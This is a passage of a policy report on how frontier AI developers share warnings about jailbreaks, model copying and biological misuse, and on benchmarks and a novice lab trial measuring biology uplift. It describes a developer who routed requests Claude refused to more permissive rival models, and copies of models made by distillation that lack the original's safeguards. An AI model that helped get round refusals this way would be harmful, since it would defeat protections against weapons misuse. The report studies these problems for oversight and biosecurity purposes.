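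AI developers might hesitate to tell officials about jailbreaks of their own models after what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said a narrow jailbreak had prompted it. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

A purely voluntary system lets a company keep a serious event from the government, and the company has most reason to do so when the event is most embarrassing. Suppose that disclosing a grave failure would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and legal trouble and bring it help worth $5 million, for a net cost of $45 million. If there were a 30% chance that the failure would come out anyway, silence would cost an average of $15 million. The company would stay silent unless the law added a penalty of more than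 $100 million for concealed failures that came out. It would disclose a near miss without any law if disclosure cost $1 million and brought help worth $5 million.

These invented figures suggest that the two arguments apply to different events. Companies may well share near misses voluntarily if the law protects them, but relying on their goodwill to report disasters is unwise. US aviation has long used both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots can report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them.

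The Forum's brief allows for both methods, so much of the disagreement is about which events companies should have to report. The Forum's members would be among the companies with that duty, which gives them an interest in keeping the list of events short. Others already consider the voluntary arrangements too weak. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, called the status quo insufficient because technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Legis1 reports that Democrats at the June 2026 hearing where Meserole testified argued that a new voluntary framework for government access to models was dangerously insufficient.

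### An invented case: a banned customer

A customer of company A asks a long series of questions about a dangerous pathogen. The customer claims to work on vaccines, but the explanation keeps changing and no institution seems to know the person. Company A's filter blocks the most worrying requests. Its staff review the account, decide the risk is too high and ban the customer. The customer may now try company B.

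Company A first has to decide whether the agreement lets it warn B. The vulnerabilities category doesn't obviously apply, because A's safeguards worked. If the customer had found a jailbreak, A could share the technique, but B could fix its model without learning who had used it. The "capabilities of concern" category would apply if the conversations had revealed that A's model could do something unexpectedly dangerous, but that warning would also be about the model, not the customer.

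The Frontier Model Forum's public definition of threats may not cover someone with dangerous intentions and a genuine account, although threats looks like the natural category and the Forum's examples of what members may share include "potential threat actors". *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". This customer opened an ordinary account, paid for it and asked questions. A could more easily call the access unauthorised if the customer had used a stolen account or a false identity. The private text may be broader, or members may read "manipulation" to include any attempt to get harmful help. The Forum could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the public definition.

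If A decides it can share, it has to choose what to send. The customer's name and email address would help B recognise the person, but would also tell a competitor about someone who may be innocent. A description of the suspicious pattern protects privacy better and could help B notice similar users, though it might not identify this one. A could also send a scrambled version of the email address, which B could compare with scrambled versions of its own customers' addresses. B would find a match only if the customer used the same address for both accounts.

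The harm from sharing names depends on how often bans are mistaken. If A bans 50 biology users a year and five of them meant harm, sending every name to the other five members could cut off 45 honest scientists from all six companies' models. Someone banned by one company can usually use another's models, but a shared list would prevent that. A would need a way to correct mistakes, and customers would need a way to appeal. The Forum's public documents describe neither, and they set no limits on personal data. Data protection law would impose some limits, especially for customers in the European Union.

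Company B can use the warning to watch for the customer, since threat detection is a permitted use. It should decide for itself whether to refuse service, partly because of antitrust law and partly because Company A may be wrong. A sensible response would be to review the account before giving it access to sensitive biology.

Neither company's action guarantees that the authorities will find out. The agreement covers exchanges between members, and the Forum doesn't promise to pass anything to the police or a health agency. Unless an incident-reporting law applies, A has to decide whether to contact the government. B might reasonably assume A has already done so, while A assumes B will if the customer reappears. The members could prevent this by agreeing that the company that bans a customer must decide within a fixed time whether to tell the authorities, and must include that decision in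 its warning.

### Whom Anthropic told about its blocked accounts

Real cases are often harder to judge than the invented one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Case | Whom Anthropic says it told |
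|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, including work on altering a mosquito-borne virus | Affected AI laboratories and government authorities |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | No one specified |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | No one specified |
| A database of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | No one specified |
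| Computer-based redesign of toxins for a national research programme | No one specified |

Anthropic banned the users in each case. It names no recipient of a warning in four cases, but it may still have warned someone, since it writes in the introduction to its report that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The biology section doesn't mention the Forum, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these warnings went through the Forum's channel.

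The first case shows why a ban by one company may not be enough. The developer had built the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations. The developer regained access within days and kept improving the system that sent biology requests to more permissive models. A warning delayed several weeks by legal review would have arrived too late to be of much use. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor, and if that company was outside the Forum, the agreement wouldn't have covered it.

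Anthropic says that in its conventional weapons cases, it told other companies when it found that the same people were also using their products. The first biology case fits this practice, but the invented case does not, because nobody yet knows whether the banned customer will go to a competitor. A company would need more confidence in its own judgment to warn others about what such a customer might do next.

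All five groups had also got round Anthropic's rules on where people may use its models, so their access was arguably unauthorised, which would bring them within the Forum's definition of a threat. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country, under a real name, would not have broken those rules. This is a strange criterion for biosecurity, because the danger comes mainly from the work, not the user's location.

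Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and the countries where the work took place, saying that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a reasonable choice for a public report, but a government would need more detail to investigate, and another developer would need enough to recognise the same activity. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so if Anthropic had sent all of them to its rivals as warnings, most would have been false alarms.

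### Results to date

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had successfully shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said this had supported their efforts to make models safer and more secure. The February update mentions the shared resources for handling dual-use requests, but it contains no counts and no example of a biological warning. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any of them.

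The claim is plausible because a company that receives a new jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day and fix whatever it finds. But the public evidence doesn't show even roughly how many warnings members have exchanged, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them.

The Forum could say more without creating an information hazard. It could publish how many warnings members sent in each category, how many concerned biology, how many members sent at least one and how long recipients typically took to respond. If biology warnings were so rare that a count could point to a particular case, it could publish a range. These figures would show whether members use the channel, though they wouldn't prove that it prevents harm.

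In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and to build more channels with governments as needed. In May, it was still working to include other companies and exploring how to share with governments. Its information-sharing page had no later update as of June, and its publications list shows no new participant through the end of July. The most recent related work is the cyber jailbreak scale from November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws.

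Adding participants would make the channel more useful but also riskier. Several important developers are outside the Forum, and a warning can't protect their models if they never receive it. But each new participant could also leak a dangerous finding. The Forum could reduce this risk by sending new participants jailbreaks that affect their own models before giving them sensitive details about biological capabilities.

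### Stopping competitors from copying models

The best-documented use of the channel is to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on another's outputs, which has little to do with biology. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the effort as protecting the companies' commercial edge, because Chinese rivals that copy their models can sell similar systems for much less.

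The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* argued in February 2026 that copying is also a safety problem, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities, including in biology, even when the outputs used to train it contain little about the subject. Improvements in general reasoning carry over to other fields. If this is right, blocking biology questions doesn't prevent a competitor from copying much of the ability needed to answer them.

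This cooperation hasn't ended the copying. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. The campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured. There might have been more exchanges without the cooperation, and better detection may partly explain why Anthropic counted so many.

The larger number of warnings about copying is weak evidence that the companies care more about their profits than about biological weapons. Copying produces millions of exchanges, so companies that treated both problems equally would still share far more warnings about copying. They also have less reason to keep quiet about copying, since they are its victims, whereas a biological warning may expose a failure in their own safeguards.

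The companies' commercial interests seem to make cooperation easier. Members have a financial reason to report copying campaigns, which usually rely on fraudulent accounts and so fit the Forum's definition of a threat well. They have a much weaker financial reason to report a legitimate customer with dangerous intentions, who also fits the definition poorly. Separate figures for biology would therefore be useful.

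### Cybersecurity's example and a proposed fusion centre

Cybersecurity has a more developed system for sharing warnings. Companies in many industries belong to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which circulate warnings about attacks. A bank that finds malicious software can send other banks a technical description of it. They can load the description into their security systems and block the same software within minutes, often without needing to know who wrote it.

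In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection, including from antitrust claims, when they share cyber threat information according to its rules. They must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The law is temporary, and Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes a June panel at which Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable urged Congress to renew it. A company that copied the arrangement for biology would want to know that the protection would last.

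Warnings about biological misuse are harder to exchange than warnings about cyberattacks. A security team can usually check whether a file is malicious, but a warning about a biology customer often depends on a judgment about someone's intentions. Cyberattacks are also common, so defenders learn quickly which warnings were useful, whereas attempts at biological weapons are rare and give companies less chance to learn this.

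The people who most need a biological warning may also work outside AI companies. If a model gains the ability to help with a new kind of threat, a rival developer can test its own model for the same ability but can't prepare vaccines or tell hospitals what to look for. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a process for reporting dangerous abilities to US government agencies and other companies, based loosely on how security researchers disclose software flaws. The Forum's agreement covers the same kind of finding but doesn't yet extend to government.

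In July 2026, Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, where companies and US intelligence agencies would share classified information about AI-related threats, starting with biology. Company staff with security clearances would work alongside government analysts, and the centre would run classified tests of models. Learning what real attackers are trying to do could help companies design better filters. The government would learn how suspicious users behave inside AI systems, which it can't easily see for itself.

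| | Cyber sharing under the 2015 law | The Forum's agreement | Proposed fusion centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies in any industry, and government | Six AI developers | AI developers and US security agencies |
| Legal protection | Set out in law | Private legal arrangements | Would need new agreements and perhaps new law |
| Personal information | Companies remove what they know is unrelated to the threat | No published rule | No identifiable user logs |
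| Government receives warnings | Yes, if a company chooses to send them | Not through the agreement so far | Yes |

Hersman would prevent officials from using what companies share for punitive regulatory or law enforcement action, and would protect companies from liability when they take part in good faith. This answers the Forum's worry that disclosure leads to punishment. But the proposal excludes identifiable user logs, so the government couldn't identify a banned customer to investigate them. Hersman also doesn't explain whether the ban on law enforcement use would protect only the companies or their customers too. In a workable version, companies might send anonymous patterns to the centre by default and reveal someone's identity only under a legal order or with evidence of an emergency.

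The centre would also be slow to build. Security clearances take time, and Hersman would limit them to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. Most of its work would be secret, so the public would know even less about it than about the Forum's channel. A month earlier, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) had argued that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Meserole also wanted the government to clarify when it might have to publish information that companies provide voluntarily.

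Meserole has the stronger argument on jailbreaks, because the Forum's members already have a channel for sharing warnings and can fix their own models. But the Forum has no authority to hold classified intelligence about biological weapons, and Hersman is probably right that improving the existing voluntary channels wouldn't give it that authority.

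## The research the Forum has paid for

The member companies can warn one another only about dangers that somebody has found, so the Forum and its AI Safety Fund have paid outside researchers to help find them. The researchers have written tests of models' biology knowledge and run a trial with novices in a real laboratory. The sums are small for this industry, but the trial was the largest public experiment on whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work when its results appeared in February 2026.

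### The AI Safety Fund

Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also founded the Forum. The philanthropic donors are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money since then.

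The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first began in April 2024 and went to researchers the fund had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. At that time the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already released, not for testing before a launch, when a warning would be most useful. The fund invited proposals for the second round around November 2024, when it published an update on its grants.

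More than 100 proposals came in, and in December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grantees, who share more than $5 million. Judging by the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, two of the projects are clearly about biology. The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect a class of protein-like biological threats, and the British company Faculty AI is automating red-team exercises for biosecurity. Two more may be partly about biology. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for AI that designs experiments. The other seven cover subjects such as cybersecurity and the oversight of AI agents.

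The Forum gives no figure for how much of the original money is left. It is probably less than half, since the second round used more than $5 million and the first round also used some. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects that deal with urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security.

In October 2026, two of the fund's donors, OpenAI and Anthropic, committed up to £200 million to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is more than 20 times the size of the whole fund. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' contribution, because they are giving credits and access to models instead of cash, and these probably cost them less than their face value. The laboratory also has a different purpose, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity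 Lab* (2026) describes as strengthening the UK's resilience to biological threats. Still, a shortage of money is unlikely to be why the fund has stayed so small.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built to find out whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the benchmark has 322 questions about dual-use research methods, many with an original photograph or microscope image. An invented, harmless example might show a dish of dying cells and ask which handling mistake best explains what happened. SecureBio makes the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

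Virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model released in November. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse without asking directly how to make a weapon.

For a human baseline, SecureBio had virologists answer questions from their own specialties. They averaged 22.1%, and a score of 31% was at about the 80th percentile. A model could therefore "beat the experts", outscoring about four out of five of them, while getting two-thirds of the questions wrong.

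When the test came out in April 2025, the leading model, OpenAI's o3, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 56% and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. That gap means little, because with 322 questions each score has a margin of error of about five points either way.

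Scores from different versions of the test are harder to compare. Beam's developer ran only the questions that don't need an image, on which experts scored 21.1%. The developer also says the full benchmark has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, rather than 322. SecureBio may have dropped some questions, or the developer may have received a different set. The text-only version would have 107 questions, which nearly doubles the margin of error, and it doesn't test the ability to read a photograph, an important part of troubleshooting at the bench.

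Beam's developer, like OpenAI and Anthropic, used the VCT in assessing its model's risks. SecureBio's tests as a group have reached more companies. Two of SecureBio's directors list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as having cited the tests in model reports or risk frameworks (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, in *SecureBio AI*). The only Forum members not on the list are Amazon and Microsoft.

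A high score on the VCT no longer helps much in deciding whether to release a model. Until early 2025, companies could cite benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts as evidence that the models were not dangerous. The VCT never provided such evidence for the best models, because o3 outscored nearly every expert from the start. The test can still help to rule out danger from a weaker model and to track progress over time. But if a leading model scores 58% instead of 50%, the company learns little about whether the model is closer to the non-expert uplift threshold.

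SecureBio has responded with harder tests, several of which it keeps private. One public example is *ABC-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents use software tools to carry out biological tasks. Its designers argue that such tasks should match successive steps in a pathway to harm, so that the combined results suggest whether a model could complete the whole pathway. SecureBio's December 2025 grant covers a similar subject, although the Forum's announcement doesn't name the benchmark.

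### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The fund also supported a benchmark on bacteria by Nemesys Insights, a US research company. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) justifies the benchmark by arguing that existing tests, with their long lists of unconnected questions, could misjudge the danger. For example, a model might fail 75% of the questions in a test, but the 25% it gets right could add up to fairly complete instructions for one task, so its low score would be falsely reassuring.

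They also criticized earlier benchmarks for concentrating on sophisticated threats, although people with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. They added that these benchmarks neglect the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, which a model could also help with.

The researchers began with the threat and divided it into broad categories of activity, then elements, then specific tasks. Each task has queries that an attacker might need to answer, and each query has prompts that a tester gives to the model. A company can add up the results at any level to see which part of the process a model helps with most, which is more useful for choosing safeguards than one overall score.

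*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web searches, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts and judged whether each one would reveal uplift over ordinary search tools. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven.

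*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which people evaluated one frontier model's answers to the prompts. It concludes that the benchmark is a workable way to assess a model's biological risk quickly, find the main sources of that risk and decide what to fix first. A pilot with a single model can't establish whether the benchmark separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Grading one run would also take experts about 168 hours at ten minutes an answer, and a company would have to repeat the work for every new model.

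The researchers admit that all benchmarks of this kind may miss something a real attacker would think of. As far as they know, nobody who writes such tests has ever planned a biological attack, so test writers have to reason from past cases.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Neither benchmark measures uplift directly. In June 2025, the Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, were funding a controlled study to measure it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results eight months later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation for funding. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts.

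The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 (BSL-2), the second lowest of four levels of containment.

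Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small amounts of liquid and measuring genetic material. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody built anything dangerous.

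The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. This in effect recreated an internet without AI, close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold. The blocking seems to have worked, since only four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI for the study.

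These were the results. The task percentages come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by the trial team.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
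| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

Four people with AI and five without it succeeded on the main outcome, so the models gave no detectable advantage. But these numbers are very small, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The strongest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would look significant.

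The AI group also tended to get further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead carries through to the later steps.

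How people used the models may explain part of the result. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Photographs can help a model diagnose a failed experiment, and they are central to the VCT. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

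### What the null result leaves open

The null result offers limited reassurance because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome includes effects ranging from AI making success about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

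A larger trial could narrow that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Easier tasks or more time would also help, because more people would finish and each participant would provide more information.

To get more out of their data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They decided on this analysis after the fact, so it counts for less than the main result. It still suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not triple the average novice's chance of success on such a task. This finding applies only to those models and to people with four hours of training in using them.

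The models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5 arrived with only two weeks of the trial left, and the companies have released several generations of models since. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to see how much of the failure was due to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

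The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only a few of which were right. By their last attempt, 27 people were using a wrong combination and another four were using the wrong method. That left 29 who had any chance of success at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice, so more than a lack of practical skill was holding people back.

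As a rough estimate, if all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task. In the actual trial, 16% of the AI group and 18% of the internet-only group completed it. The true figure would probably be lower than 32%, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Participants would still have had to complete the other two core tasks.

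Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, in October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The two findings are compatible, since choosing from 17 pieces is easier than designing a whole plasmid.

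It's also unclear whether a trial like this makes attacks look harder or easier than they are. Unlike a real novice, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, had no reason to hide, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial could overstate the danger. But a determined attacker might spend much longer than 156 hours, learn to use the models well or find an easier route.

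SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) press that last point in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience to protect it. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the novices learned to keep cells alive using only the internet, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder. But fewer than one in five in either group completed the DNA or virus tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable barrier to those.

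### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, what share of novices would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

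Despite their expertise, the virologists overestimated how well the internet-only group would do, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, though, and the difference between the groups may partly be chance. Companies that rely on experts to judge how much a model would help a novice could make the same mistake.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. Even a fivefold uplift therefore only about doubled their original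 estimate, presumably because an attacker needs much more than these laboratory skills.

Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. They made it before the new analysis of the models' mistakes, and Parry and colleagues note that progress on benchmarks has been faster than most forecasters expected.

### Repeating the trial

Active Site has said it is committed to repeating and refining the study. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work, and the newest item on the AI Safety Fund's page is the December 2025 round of grants. Interest has grown in the meantime. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, summarised a September Financial Times report about technology companies scrambling to reduce the threat. In that report, an AI safety expert warned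 of a "Mythos" moment for biology, a sudden jump in ability like the one Anthropic's model had brought to cyberattacks. Chivers mentions no new laboratory trial.

Finding people who can run a trial like this is harder than funding it. A team of four worked on this one full-time for more than a year. Writing for METR, a researcher who worked on the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the VCT. The fund's second round would have paid for at least two such trials. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are in place.

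Such trials are too slow for a company to use when deciding whether to release a particular model. A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The METR author therefore suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether companies are still interpreting the quicker benchmarks correctly. If a trial found a problem, the companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

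That would work for models a company runs on its own computers, but not for models anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. It also assumes that the safeguards are ready. A filter for biology requests can take months to build, and a company that waits for an alarming trial before starting will have no filter during those months.

A new trial should probably not copy the old one exactly. The same setup would allow a comparison between 2025 and 2026, but it would again produce very few successes on the main outcome. The researchers could keep the tasks and use progress through the smaller steps as the main outcome, since this revealed more than the count of successes. Other threats need different studies. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for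 original research.

### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

The companies whose models are being tested help pay for all of this work. They share an interest in results that make their products look safe, or at least no more dangerous than their existing safeguards can handle. Funding the work through the Forum makes it harder for one company to pressure a researcher, but it doesn't remove the interest all six share.

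The trial shows how good design can limit this problem. Before any participant started, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, which prevented them from choosing a more convenient one later. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with an auditable method. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, and the team wrote its analysis code, which is now public, before learning the group assignments. The researchers lowered the standard for success in the virus task after the trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favour one group.

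Hong and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge help from staff at all six member companies with the study's design and operations. Some of that help was practical, such as providing models without safety filters. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the main result doesn't show which company's model helped most. Allowing switching was a sensible way to imitate how a real person would behave, and it also spared the companies a potentially awkward comparison.

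Control over publication is a more serious concern. In June 2025, the Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. The board authorised publication, but two of the funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, is one of the ten members named in the paper. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or running of the study, but they don't say how the board reached its decisions or whether it asked for changes.

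A body that includes the Forum's director is not fully independent of the Forum, though one vote in ten is unlikely to have decided the outcome. Somebody had to check the results for information hazards. The companies could keep that check and remove most of the doubt about independence by letting funders comment on hazards without taking part in the decision to publish.

The Forum had also described the trial publicly before it began, which gave some protection against the results going unpublished, because people would have noticed. Outsiders likewise have the titles of the 11 projects from December 2025 and can check over the next few years which of them lead to a publication.

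SecureBio's position is more complicated because it depends on the companies in several ways. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 it received multiple grants from the Forum, carried out evaluation projects with frontier developers and licensed its tests to several of them. A testing organisation that sells to the companies it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It may also have a reason to present biological risk as serious, since that is why customers buy its tests. SecureBio is less dependent on any one customer because it also has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and part of a contract with the EU's AI Office.

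SecureBio's record gives some grounds for trust. It published its unfavourable finding about an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and its staff helped write the analysis suggesting that the trial had understated what newer models can do. Both findings were inconvenient for the companies. Published contract terms would be stronger protection, because outsiders can't currently see whether a developer may delay or veto a report.

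The fund became less independent when it passed from Meridian, which the Forum had called its independent administrator, to the Forum. In announcing the second round, the Forum described a "rigorous review process" but did not identify the reviewers, say who made the final choice, or give the amounts of individual grants. SecureBio's account mentions support for work on operational security, which doesn't match the title of its one project on the December list. That money may have come from the first round or from the Forum's own budget.

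The Forum could publish the size and source of each grant, the names of the reviewers and the terms on which a funder may withhold results, none of which would help an attacker. It could also hand the remaining money to another outside administrator, as the donors originally intended.

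## Whether coordination has changed what companies do

AI companies take many more precautions against biological misuse than they did when the Forum began in 2023. But over the same period their models became more capable, governments passed laws, and outside testers found weaknesses, so judging the Forum's effect requires estimating what its members would have done without it.

### How to separate the Forum's effect from everything else

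Companies that sign an agreement might have improved without it, so comparing their practice before and after isn't enough to show its effect. In an invented example, the members of a forum agree on biological safeguards, and over the next year the share of dangerous questions their models refuse rises from 60% to 85%. At companies outside the forum, the share rises from 40% to 60% that year. If the members would otherwise have improved by the same 20 points, membership can explain at most 5 of their 25 points. Economists call this comparison of the two changes "difference in differences".

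Even those 5 points depend on the assumption that, without membership, the members' refusal rate would have risen by as many percentage points as the outsiders' did. The members might instead have matched the outsiders' proportional change. The outsiders cut the share of dangerous questions that their models answer by a third, from 60% to 40%. If the members would also have cut theirs by a third on their own, from 40% to about 27%, their refusal rate would have reached about 73%, and membership could explain up to 12 points.

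Members may also have been likely to improve faster than outsiders without the Forum, since it admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines. This would make membership look more effective than it is. The Forum's public briefs could bias the comparison the other way. If outsiders follow them, part of the outsiders' improvement is due to the Forum, and subtracting that improvement from the members' understates the Forum's effect.

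The most detailed public measurements of models' refusals of biology requests began in 2026, too late to record how members and non-members changed after the Forum's first briefs. They still allow a comparison of the two groups, and they include some older models.

### How often models refuse hazardous questions

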